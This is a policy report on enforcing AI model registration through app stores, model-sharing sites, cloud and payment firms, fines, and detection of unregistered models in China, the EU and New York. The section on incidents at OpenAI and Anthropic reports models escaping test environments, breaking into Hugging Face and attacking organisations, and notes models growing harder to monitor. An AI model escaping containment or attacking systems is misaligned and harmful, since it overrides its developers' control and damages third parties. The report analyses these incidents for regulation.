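Article 13 of China's rules on deep synthesis, in force since January 2023, requires app stores and "other application distribution platforms" to check a service's security assessment and filing. If a service breaks the rules, they must respond, for example by refusing to list it, suspending it or removing it (AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) reproduces the text in English). Article 19 makes the check easier by requiring a provider that has filed to display its filing number and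 link to the public record.

Generative AI services and locally registered apps must also display their registration numbers, so an app store reviewer only has to look up one number among about 2,200 public entries.

That adds little to what the stores already do. Huawei reports that its store completed more than a million listing reviews in 2022, 98 percent of them within 24 hours. It also retested about 300,000 apps and dealt with more than 80,000 that broke its rules. Huawei's *2023 Annual Security and Privacy Report* includes a review of developers' permits among the checks before listing.

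A reviewer can confirm that a filing number is real and belongs to the model the app names, but can't see which model the app uses. An app could display a Chinese model's filing number and send its users' questions to an American model. Test questions might expose this, though the developer could wait until after the review to switch models. Retesting apps after release is probably the better safeguard.

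The best-known removal in China, that of ChatGPT-style apps in 2023, came before the generative AI filing system. Apple took down more than 100 apps on 1 August and told developers it was acting on government orders, according to TechNode's *Apple widely removing generative AI apps from China's App Store* (2023).

Apple also removed Spark, a chatbot from the Chinese company iFlytek, but it was back in the store the next morning after an update (Shen, in *Apple removes over a hundred ChatGPT-like apps in China*). The episode shows that a store can act quickly and can easily remove a product that needs only a small correction.

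More recent cases mostly concern other breaches. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* reports that in November 2025 the CAC had apps removed for failing to label AI-generated content properly. One of ten cases that the CAC published that September comes closer, since it involved the security assessment for deep synthesis (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration of China published typical network security cases*, 2025). In November 2026 Apple removed the chatbot app Talkie from its stores worldwide, after ABC News and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported on AI characters and children (Seyfferth, *Apple entfernt den KI-Chatbot Talkie weltweit aus dem App Store*, 2026). No store is known to have caught an app in any of these cases through a missing or false filing number.

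China has nevertheless extended the approach to AI companions. Under its 2026 rules, stores must verify that an app has completed the required assessments and filings before listing it, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Stores may be especially useful because they know roughly how many people have downloaded an app, and could warn the regulator when the app nears the number of users that triggers a further assessment.

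### DeepSeek in European app stores

EU law doesn't require app stores to check whether a provider has notified the Commission of its model. The closest European example is from 2025, when data protection authorities tried to restrict the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek.

On 28 January, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek how it handled personal data. According to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026), DeepSeek replied the next day that it had withdrawn its app from the Italian stores and that EU data protection law didn't apply to it. Italian customers saw a notice in Apple's store that the app wasn't available in their country, and one in Google's that the download wasn't supported there. ThePrint reported that people who had already installed the app could still use it.

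The website also remained accessible, although DeepSeek was restricting new sign-ups because of cyberattacks (Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation*). On 30 January the Garante banned DeepSeek from processing Italian users' data, relying partly on the website as evidence that the company was still serving Italians. The ban was still in force a year later.

In May 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to withdraw its apps from the German app stores, stop sending personal data to China, or meet the legal conditions for those transfers. When DeepSeek didn't comply, Kamp reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content on 27 June (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025)). Kamp could have fined DeepSeek but decided against it because Berlin couldn't collect the money in China, according to The Edge Singapore (2025).

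The notice relied on Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Under that article, anyone can report illegal content, but the platform decides whether to remove it. Google said it didn't intend to remove the app, and Apple had not replied by August, according to Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back*. Christakis and Raj found that both stores still offered the app in Germany in January 2026.

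South Korea had more success. Its privacy regulator recommended a suspension, and DeepSeek withdrew the app from local stores on 15 February 2025, though existing users kept access. The company appointed a local representative, rewrote its privacy policy and stopped sending users' prompts to another Chinese company. The app returned to the stores on 28 April. Christakis and Raj attribute the difference partly to the Korean regulator's record of tough enforcement, including an order that a company destroy AI models. DeepSeek may also have cared more about the Korean market than about any single European one.

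A Greek case is more encouraging for registration. On 21 May 2025 Greece's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to appoint a representative in the EU, and the company did so a week later. Christakis and Raj conclude that regulators may get faster results from duties where the breach is clear and the remedy specific. Registration is such a duty. An app store can't easily judge whether a company protects data properly in China, but it could act if the Commission stated that a provider had failed to notify the Commission of a particular model.

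The EU's ban on apps that generate fake nude images took effect on 2 December 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that the Commission is questioning Google, Apple and Meta about how such apps reach users. A store can often recognise these apps from their descriptions, but it would need a list from the regulator to recognise an app built on an undeclared model.

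### Model-sharing platforms

Platforms such as Hugging Face distribute model weights, so they could block an open-weight model before thousands of people download it. Anyone with a Hugging Face account can upload a model. Automated scanners look for malware and files that could run harmful code, and users can report models that break the platform's content rules. Hugging Face can then restrict or remove a model, as it did in 2022 with one trained on posts from an offensive internet forum.

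These checks concern security and content. Hugging Face doesn't appear to check whether a developer has registered a model, and none of the registration laws described so far clearly requires it to.

With about two million models on the site, staff couldn't investigate every upload, but they wouldn't have to. Software can read the number of parameters from a model's files. By the usual formula, a model with 20 billion parameters would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP only if its developer trained it on this many tokens:

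10^25 ÷ (6 × 2 × 10^10) ≈ 8.3 × 10^13

That is 83 trillion tokens, more than five times as many as in the earlier example of a 400-billion-parameter model. A platform could therefore skip models with fewer than 20 billion parameters and miss very few that belong on the register. The exceptions would be small models whose developers had done an unusual amount of later training.

For larger models, the platform could use its upload form to ask for a registration number, a statement that the model is exempt, or the name of the model it derives from. It could check the number automatically and pass claims of exemption, which it couldn't check from the files alone, to the regulator. Ancestry tests might expose some false claims about a model's parent.

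After removing a model, a platform can use hashes to block exact copies, but users can still upload altered ones or use another platform. Developers can also release models without a platform. The French company Mistral has done this by posting a link to a file-sharing network, where users download pieces of the file from one another.

### Cloud services, payment companies and public buyers

A cloud company that sells access to other developers' models is probably the easiest intermediary for regulators to use. It offers far fewer models than Hugging Face, usually knows who supplies each one, and controls the servers or the connection that customers use to reach them. Checking a few hundred registration numbers would cost very little. If a regulator suspended a model's registration, the company could cut off all its customers' access to that model within minutes, which is close to the off-switch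 that Hadfield describes.

Cloud companies know much less about models that customers run on rented chips. Customers may encrypt their files, and many businesses would object to their provider inspecting those files. A rental contract could require customers to declare any frontier model, but this would mostly identify customers who were honest or careless.

Payment companies know even less, because they see who receives the money but not which model it pays for, so they could act only if the regulator named a company. Their influence can still be considerable. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, lost its card processor over sexual content. But cutting off a company's payments stops all its sales, including sales of products that comply with the law, and has no effect on free models. It seems best used as a last resort against a company that has ignored an order.

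Governments can also refuse to buy unregistered models. This wouldn't require a new duty on private businesses, since government contracts can require suppliers to list the models in their products and give each one's registration number. A supplier that lied would risk losing the contract, which may deter it more than a small fine would.

The restrictions on DeepSeek show that public bodies, as customers, can act quickly. In February 2025 Belgium ordered federal employees to uninstall DeepSeek from work devices. Shared Services Canada, which runs computing systems for 43 federal departments, blocked it on the mobile devices it controls, according to Christakis and Raj. These decisions were about security and privacy, but officials could enforce a registration requirement in the same way. Such enforcement would not affect developers that don't sell to governments, directly or through a contractor.

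### What gets past the intermediaries

Each intermediary can refuse only what passes through its own business. The table shows who could still act when a model is offered outside the app stores.

| Where the unregistered model is | Who could still refuse it | Who could keep using it |
|---|---|---|
| On a website | The cloud company that hosts it, or a payment company | Users of a free site on the developer's own servers |
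| Already downloaded | Business customers of anyone who sells a service built on it | Anyone who runs it privately |
| On a foreign host | Payment companies, or internet providers ordered to block the site | Users who get around the block or find another copy |
| Inside the developer's company | A cloud company that rents it chips, if the law required a check | A developer with its own data centre |

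DeepSeek is a good test of these limits because people could use it in several ways. According to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, downloads of its models from Hugging Face rose by 960 percent in the nine months after it released R1. Regulators in several countries were investigating its chatbot during those months. The increase shows that a model's weights can keep spreading while regulators investigate its app. However, the figure counts worldwide downloads, not users, so it doesn't show that European restrictions failed in Europe.

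Some users don't need an app store or a download page to get a model. Christakis and Raj cite Microsoft research that found DeepSeek already installed on, or built into, some Chinese phones, including Huawei's. A phone maker could check whether the model was registered before selling the phone, as McKernon and colleagues suggest, but only if it sold phones in a country that required the check.

DeepSeek's market share stayed low in North America and Europe, and Christakis and Raj think the investigations, bans and warnings helped to limit it. Western users also had plenty of other chatbots, so it is hard to tell how much the restrictions contributed. Making a product less convenient and less respectable may keep most businesses away from it, but is much less likely to stop someone who wants a particular model for a harmful purpose.

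App stores and hosting platforms are least useful for enforcing rules on models that developers use only internally. A developer that trains a model in its own data centre and uses it for research doesn't need a store, a host or a customer. A law that relied on these intermediaries could therefore miss the most capable model in the country, even if it covered nearly every popular chatbot.

### Turning companies into censors or licensors

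Some critics object that this kind of enforcement gives private companies a job that belongs to courts and regulators. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns*, which summarises an article by Christakis, warns that notices like Berlin's could make Apple and Google "quasi-judicial arbiters" of complicated legal disputes. Christakis also argues that Berlin's legal theory was doubtful. The commissioner accused DeepSeek of unlawfully transferring data to China, but under EU guidelines a foreign company that collects data directly from users isn't making a "transfer". DeepSeek may have broken other data protection rules, but a store that removed the app would have been acting on a questionable claim.

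Christakis would leave such cases to the data protection authorities where possible. If a company has no EU office and refuses to cooperate, he would have authorities issue a formal order under Article 9 of the Digital Services Act as a last resort. Unlike Berlin's notice, this order would be binding, and the company could appeal against it.

A registration law could follow the same approach. The regulator would decide whether a model had to be on the register, and the store would only enforce that decision. This would work well for models the regulator knew about, but for the rest, stores would still have to decide what to do about an app with no registration number. If a mistake could lead to a large fine, they would have a reason to reject anything doubtful, because one small app earns a store very little. A legislature could protect stores that had checked the register in good faith,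 and require them to give developers a reason for any rejection and time to correct an error, which took iFlytek less than a day.

Large intermediaries may also have a commercial interest in the outcome. Google, for example, runs an app store and sells its own AI models, so it could benefit if a rival were delayed. Checking a public list would leave it less room for favouritism than judging safety would.

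In *The Foreign Censorship Threat Part II* (2026), the US House Judiciary Committee accuses the European Commission of using the Digital Services Act to impose its speech rules worldwide. The report is part of an investigation into foreign laws that the committee says lead companies to censor Americans. A registration check needn't have worldwide effect, because stores can remove an app in one country and keep it in others, as happened with DeepSeek in Italy.

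The free-speech objection is much stronger if the government can refuse to register a model. A New York filing doesn't restrict what a chatbot may discuss, so a store that asked for proof of it wouldn't be judging speech. In China, officials can reject a filing because of a model's answers about politics. A Chinese store that demands a filing number is therefore helping to enforce censorship, even if its staff never read the model's output.

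## Penalties, investigations and the compliance record

App stores and cloud companies can cut an unregistered developer off from its customers, and the regulator can penalise the developer directly. The possible penalties range from $1,000 a day in New York to 3 percent of worldwide turnover in the EU. There is little record of their use, because New York's duty hasn't taken effect and the EU has had its powers only since August 2026. China publishes long lists of services that have filed, but very little about those that haven't.

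### What it costs not to register

From January, New York will fine a large developer $1,000 for each day it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model without a disclosure statement. A year of fines would total $365,000, about 0.07 percent of the $500 million in revenue at which the duty starts. The FRONTIER Act bill would set a fine of $10,000 a day. Senator Warner's Secure AI Act would set one of at least $100,000 a day, but for refusing to give the National Security Agency access to a model.

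The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a blog by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The limit is therefore €15 million for any provider with a turnover of €500 million or less, including one with no revenue.

The table shows what a year-long breach could cost a company with $10 billion in annual revenue.

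| Regime | Breach | Penalty | Cost after one year | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | No disclosure statement | $1,000 a day | $365,000 | 0.004% |
| FRONTIER Act bill | No disclosure statement | $10,000 a day | $3.65 million | 0.04% |
| Secure AI Act bill | Refusing the NSA access to a model | At least $100,000 a day | At least $36.5 million | At least 0.4% |
| European Union | No notice to the Commission | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Up to $300 million | Up to 3% |
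| China | No algorithm filing | Up to 100,000 yuan, and possible suspension | Up to about $14,000, plus lost business | 0.0001% |

For this company, the EU's maximum fine equals more than 800 years of New York's fines. Actual EU fines could be far lower, because the Act requires the Commission to consider how serious a breach was and how long it lasted. The Commission can fine a provider only if it acted intentionally or negligently, so a developer whose honest and careful estimate of its training compute was 20 percent too low would probably not be fined.

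New York's fine could even be smaller than the cost of registering. In the earlier example, five companies shared the office's $10 million budget and paid $2 million each. If the state collected only the daily fine, a company would save more than $1.6 million a year by not registering. The state would presumably try to recover the unpaid share too, and few large companies would want to tell investors and customers that they were operating illegally. The fine should be enough to make a company that forgot to file do so, but it is unlikely to deter one that is deliberately avoiding registration.

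Other breaches of New York's law, such as failing to report a safety incident, carry penalties of up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones. The daily fines for not registering would take nearly three years to reach $1 million.

A daily fine gives a company that has missed the deadline a reason to file quickly. Filing 30 days late would cost $30,000 in New York and $300,000 under the federal bill. After two years, though, a company that came forward would be admitting to a debt of $730,000 in New York or $7.3 million under the bill, and might prefer to stay quiet. Competition authorities have a similar problem with cartels, and many reduce or waive the fine for a company that confesses, which a registration law could also do.

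China's fines are the smallest. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms allow fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan if a company refuses to correct a breach or the case is serious. The smallest local filing reward that Qian found, 500,000 yuan, is five times the largest of these fines. For breaches that other laws don't cover, the Interim Measures on generative AI provide for warnings, orders to correct the problem and suspension of the service, which is the penalty a company with a popular chatbot would worry about most.

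### China's filing totals

China added 446 generative AI filings in 2025, bringing the total to 748, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) records the batches that the CAC announced on 17 March and 13 May. The table's later rows come from the June and October totals.

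| Period | New filings | Total at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the end of 2024 | 302 | 302 |
| 2025 | 446 | 748 |
| January and February 2026 | 48 | 796 |
| March and April 2026 | 72 | 868 |
| May and June 2026 | 120 | 988 |
| July and August 2026 | 124 | 1,112 |
| September and October 2026 | 133 | 1,245 |

China added 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Local registrations grew even faster over the same period, from 435 to 955.

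Several things could explain the increase. Companies may be launching more services, local rewards and guidance may have made filing more attractive, or app stores may be refusing more apps without a filing number. Many of the new entries may also belong to services that had already been running for months without one. The public records are not detailed enough to settle this.

### Chinese penalties for unfiled services

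The CAC doesn't appear to publish a matching list of refusals and penalties. The largest figure available comes from a campaign against the misuse of AI that the CAC began in April 2025. Its targets included companies that offered generative AI to the public without filing or registering. In June the CAC reported that officials had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products in the first phase, including apps and the small programs that run inside them.

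The 3,500 products covered by the campaign are about three times the number of filings and local registrations combined at the end of 2025 (1,183). It is unclear how many of them had failed to file, because the campaign also covered other offences, such as apps that fake nude images, and the CAC didn't give a breakdown. Some of the products may also have been too minor to need a filing.

It is hard to find a company that the authorities named and punished in 2025 or 2026 only for lacking a generative AI filing, and the recent app removals mostly concerned other breaches. Perhaps most companies file. Officials may also prefer to tell a company privately to suspend its service until it has filed, which would leave no public record.

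### The EU's year without sanctions

Between August 2025 and August 2026, providers had to notify the Commission of their systemic-risk models but faced no fine if they didn't. The AI Office relied on informal talks. In March 2026, one of its officials complained that larger providers had been hesitant to share information, including a legally required summary of training data, while some smaller ones had been forthcoming (Bertuzzi (2026)). This is one official's impression, but the office already knew these companies and was talking to them. A legal duty without a penalty probably did even less to bring in providers it hadn't heard of.

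The Commission also postponed work on the criteria for designating a model as posing systemic risk. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in February that an internal document from early 2026 gave this work lower priority. The delay makes it less clear which models below the compute threshold could be designated.

Detailed rules for using the new powers took effect on 10 August 2026, eight days after the powers themselves, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. A case could go through these steps:

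1. The AI Office talks to the provider informally.
2. It sends a request for information. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the request must include its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline.
3. It evaluates the model itself or appoints independent experts to do so. The European Commission can ask for access through a programming interface or by other technical means, including access to the source code.
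4. It requires the provider to reduce a risk or, in a serious case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. It opens proceedings that can end in a fine. The provider can see the file and respond to the preliminary findings.

The Commission doesn't have to follow this order exactly. But every step is directed at a particular provider, so these powers are of little use against a developer that nobody suspects.

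A recall could hurt a large company more than a fine, because the company would lose its European customers. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier raised the possibility of a recall on 11 September, when a journalist asked about recent incidents at AI companies. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned recalls in connection with specific incidents. A recall would mean switching off access in Europe to a model that runs on the provider's servers, but it would do little about open-weight models already in circulation.

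### Who does the enforcing

Only a few dozen of the AI Office's roughly 140 staff work on the most advanced models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates these models had 36 people in late July. Agence Europe reports over 40 in the AI safety unit, so the two sources may have counted differently.

Kumar and Manning's median forecast was 77 models above the EU threshold by the end of 2026. If all of them were on the European market, a unit of 36 people would have about two models each. The staff would have plenty of time to read such short notices, but they must also read safety reports, test models and look into incidents. Searching for developers that sent no notice is the easiest task to put off, because it has no deadline and nobody is waiting for an answer.

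The office does have outside help from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, and its lead scientific adviser is Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

National governments are further behind. Only eight member states had named their contact points for market surveillance by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The delay shouldn't affect notices about systemic-risk models, which the AI Office handles itself. It matters more for high-risk AI systems, because national authorities enforce most of the rules on them.

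### The first requests for information

The Commission first used its new powers in the last week of August. On 1 September it announced that it had sent requests to more than 30 companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Such requests can come before a formal investigation, but don't start one.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that these companies had been sent two separate sets of questions. Some coverage gave the impression that they had all received the same ones. For example, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and training.

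The Commission sent the security questions to some developers of the most advanced models. It asked how they prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside testers, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen said not every provider received these questions, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them.

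The figure of more than 30 companies refers to the copyright questions. Virkkunen said these questions went to developers that hadn't published the required summary of their training data or hadn't answered informal questions about copyright. The figure is therefore not a count of the EU's developers of systemic-risk models, or of companies the EU suspects of unsafe practices.

The copyright requests are the closest thing to a public check on who has met a disclosure duty. The Commission could see that summaries were missing because they have to be public and it already knew which companies should have published one. Notices about systemic-risk models are confidential, so nobody outside the Commission can check whether one is missing. As Virkkunen described them, neither set of questions was about undeclared models.

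If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one, and the company can be fined for not answering it. WSGR Data Advisor adds that inaccurate answers can also lead to a fine. A direct question therefore puts more pressure on a developer than the general duty to notify. A company that fails to notify can claim that it misunderstood the rules, but it would find a false answer much harder to explain.

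### The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's most serious inquiries so far concern OpenAI and Anthropic. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post, according to Yicai. But Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the break-in under the AI Act. Both accounts could be true if the notice came after the blog post. The Code of Practice gives companies up to five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach, so a company can publish the news before its report is due.

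Registration would not have warned the Commission of either incident. At most it would have helped officials work out whom to question afterwards, but they already knew both companies.

In October the Commission sent both companies requests for more information. Uuk reports that it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as an investigation, but the Commission has been more careful with the term. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests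 and was still assessing the replies.

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) noted in October that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess the risks of internal research.

The outcome could also affect registration. If the Commission established that the Act's safety duties apply to a model during internal testing, developers would find it harder to argue that they needn't notify the Commission of internal-only models. If the Commission lost in court, other developers would have a precedent for not disclosing such models. However, OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models in Europe, so a ruling about them might not settle the legal position of a laboratory that has never released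 anything.

### Why the totals are not compliance rates

China publishes a figure close to the number of services that companies have declared, but nobody knows how many they should have declared, so regulators cannot calculate a compliance rate.

The published totals of Chinese filings do not show what share of the services that needed a filing had one. The list grew by two-thirds, from 748 services at the end of 2025 to 1,245 at the end of October 2026. To illustrate with invented figures, if 1,000 services needed a filing at the end of 2025, about 75 percent would have complied. If 2,500 needed one by the end of October 2026, the rate would have fallen to 50 percent, but if 1,300 did, it would have risen to 96 percent.

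The total on the CAC's list is cumulative, so it may include services that have since closed. One entry can also cover several generations of a model, as DeepSeek's does, so the total isn't a reliable count of models.

Less is public in the EU, where the Commission doesn't appear to have disclosed how many notices it has received or how many arrived late. It says most of the relevant providers have signed the Code of Practice, but it can count only the providers it has identified. Providers of many older models have until August 2027 to comply, so a missing notice isn't necessarily a breach.

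The number of penalties is also a poor measure of compliance. If a regulator fined nobody for five years, every developer might have registered, or the regulator might have failed to find those that hadn't. A rise in fines could mean that more companies were breaking the rules or that the regulator had hired more investigators.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, scored 24 countries on their readiness to govern advanced AI. Only six had relatively stable arrangements for registering AI systems, auditing their activity and detecting unusual behaviour, while 16 had such arrangements for setting and updating standards.

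The researchers looked for public evidence, such as a filing requirement, a public register or a record of inspections, up to 31 August 2026. They counted EU law for France, Germany and Italy, and warned that a country might have arrangements they hadn't found. The score also combines registration with auditing and detection, so a country could have a good register and still score poorly. The contributors included Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and other companies that have to file in China, though the scoring rules are public and fairly specific.

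This is reasonable evidence that many governments have written rules without building much capacity to monitor developers, but it doesn't measure how many developers comply. A country with a filing law, a public list and some record of inspections could do well on the registration part of the score even if half its developers had never registered.

Regulators could publish more useful figures without revealing any company's secrets, especially how many declarations arrived late and how many arrived only after officials had contacted the company. If the CAC reported that 40 of the 133 services in its latest batch had opened to the public before filing, readers would know that late filing was common. Estimating how many services had never filed would still require evidence from outside the register.

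## Finding models that were never registered

A regulator can look for unregistered models by compiling a list of existing models independently of the register and then comparing the list with the register. Officials then have to find out why any model on the list has no matching entry.

A model that appears unregistered often has an innocent explanation. It may be below the compute threshold, exempt by law, or registered under another name. Hunter Alpha would have looked undeclared for about a week even if Xiaomi had notified every regulator. Officials therefore need to question the developer before accusing it.

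### Public trackers and leaderboards

Epoch AI has probably come closest to making such a list. To find models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, its researchers went through recent releases from companies known to have enough chips, including Google, OpenAI and ByteDance, and looked more briefly at other developers. They also checked the most downloaded large models on Hugging Face.

Then they searched leaderboards, which rank models by test scores or users' votes. They looked more closely at any model that scored at least as well as the weakest one known to have crossed the threshold. For Chinese models, they used two leaderboards that focus on China and set a slightly lower bar. This kind of search can turn up developers that nobody thought to check. The final list includes a model from Aramco, the Saudi oil company.

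The search works less well for models that generate images or video, because there are no standard tests for them. Epoch AI compared their quality with that of models whose training compute it roughly knew, and considered how many chips each developer had. It found no audio, biology or game-playing models above the threshold.

Epoch AI's estimates of training compute from test scores can be wrong by much more than the average factor of 2.2. Epoch AI overestimated DeepSeek-V2's compute by a factor of 4.6, and its 90 percent range for the error goes up to a factor of five. Officials with limited time could therefore start with unregistered models whose estimates are more than five times the threshold. A model estimated at 6 × 10^25 FLOP probably belongs on the EU's list even if the estimate is far too high, whereas one at 1.5 × 10^25 may not.

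Epoch AI doesn't use this method for reasoning models, because their scores also depend on how much computing they do while answering. It also counts a model and its fine-tuned versions as one, so its list is little help in finding unregistered derivatives.

The list of 33 models dates from mid-2025 and is well out of date, although Epoch AI's wider database covers more than 3,700. Kumar and Manning treat counts from that database as a lower bound, and Epoch AI acknowledges in *Data on AI Models* that its coverage depends on what companies and researchers make public. A regulator could probably do better by paying a few people to maintain a list full time, though their job would get harder every year. Epoch AI warns that the growing number of models could make even a threshold of 10^26 FLOP difficult to operate within a few years.

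### Estimating what both lists miss

Comparing the lists also gives a rough estimate of how many models are on neither. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then catch some more and check how many of those are marked.

Suppose a register contains 40 models and an independent tracker has found 30, of which 24 are on both lists. The tracker has found 24 of the 40 registered models, or 60 percent. If it has also found 60 percent of all models, then its 30 models are 60 percent of the total:

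40 × 30 / 24 = 50

On this estimate, 10 models are unregistered. The tracker has found six of them, and the other four are on neither list.

With numbers this small, chance can affect the estimate considerably. The two lists contain 46 different models, and the usual formula for sampling error gives an upper limit of about 55. If officials failed to recognise three of the 24 matches because the developers had used different names, the overlap would fall to 21 and the estimate would rise to 57. The estimate would also be too high if some models on the tracker's list were below the threshold.

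The bigger problem is that the calculation assumes the tracker is as likely to find an unregistered model as a registered one. But famous companies are more likely to register their models, and those models are also easier to find. This makes the overlap larger than chance would produce, so the estimate is too low.

Secret models are the extreme case, because the estimate misses them entirely. Suppose the example included ten more models that their developers neither registered nor mentioned in public. These would be on neither list, so the figures of 40, 30 and 24 would stay the same and the estimate would still be 50. The true total would be 60, with 20 unregistered models instead of 10. The estimate is therefore best treated as a count of released models.

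The European Commission could already make this calculation, because it knows which providers have notified it. Outsiders can't until it publishes its list.

A simpler check would work for apps in China, where the list is public. A researcher could pick 200 chatbots at random from the app stores and look up their filing or registration numbers. If 170 had valid numbers, the researcher could estimate that about 85 percent of the chatbots in those stores do, give or take five percentage points. The researcher would still have to check whether each of the other 30 needed a number.

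### Data centres and electricity

A developer needs chips, electricity and staff to train an internal-only model. Outsiders may be able to see some of these, even though the model has no download page, leaderboard score or customers.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check, because analysts can't rely on company publications alone. Cooling equipment is the most useful thing to look for. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a data centre with 10,000 Nvidia H100s, or chips of equivalent power, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or a large chiller plant, though the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. A cooling tower on a building that size is unusual in the United States, where only 3 percent of commercial buildings of up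 to about 18,500 square metres have one.

Smaller data centres look much more ordinary than large ones. In one test, a program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Four sites is a tiny sample, but the result fits what Koopmanschap and Barten describe about cooling equipment.

The table combines their descriptions with the time each data centre would need to reach the two compute thresholds if its H100s ran at half their top speed.

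| Number of H100s | Approximate power | Cooling equipment | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | 23 days | 8 months |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 8 months | 6 years |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 6 years | 64 years |

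Satellite images are better suited to finding models above the American threshold than those above the EU's. A data centre with 1,000 chips is hard to recognise in such images. It could train a model above the EU threshold in eight months, but would need six years to train one above the American threshold.

Electricity records have similar limits. They can help identify data centres, which use a lot of power at a steady rate day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories also draw power steadily, and the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts. Investigators could check those one by one, but there are perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Officials also need the electricity company's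 cooperation, which a national regulator can get at home but not abroad.

Epoch AI has used permits, company documents and satellite images to catalogue the largest AI data centres. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the sites it has located hold 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, and it has traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them. Knowing which company owns the chips is enough to send it a letter, even if their location is unknown.

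### From a data centre to a model

Finding a data centre does little to help officials find an unregistered model, because most large data centres belong to well-known companies that use them for many things, including answering customers' questions. Officials can still compare a company's total computing capacity with the work it has declared.

For example, 100,000 H100s running at half speed for a year could perform about 1.6 × 10^27 operations. Suppose the company can show that it used half of that to serve customers and 4 × 10^26 to train the models it has declared. That leaves 4 × 10^26 operations unexplained, which is four times the American threshold.

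If a company's chips could have done more computation than its known models needed, officials would have a good reason to ask for its records, but they wouldn't yet have evidence of another model. The company may have used the extra capacity for failed experiments, which don't count towards the EU's threshold, or left the chips idle for months. The calculation is also much harder when a developer rents chips from several cloud companies, because no single data centre shows its total use.

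### Suppliers, staff and public contracts

Data centres need other specialised equipment besides chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests looking for data centres using public statements and confidential documents from the companies that supply this equipment. A supplier of cooling equipment, for example, may know about a new site before it is visible in overhead images.

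Financial records and job advertisements are more useful for finding developers than for finding models. A laboratory that has raised $3 billion and is hiring engineers with experience of very large training runs is probably training something, even if it has no product. Such a laboratory would be exempt from registration in New York and under the FRONTIER Act bill, so officials might discover it from these sources without finding any breach. Investors may also announce funding months before the laboratory uses it to buy any chips.

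Public contracts can name particular models. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI-related procurement documents that the Chinese military published over three years. The documents show the military buying advanced American chips, as well as models that developers had trained on American computing power or distilled from American models. China's filing system excludes military research, so these documents cover some of what its register leaves out. But they contain only what the military was willing to publish, and a contract doesn't show that the supplier delivered the model.

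### Employees and other informants

A company's own staff are the best source on a model that nobody else has used. They may know its name, size and what the company uses it for, none of which a satellite image can show.

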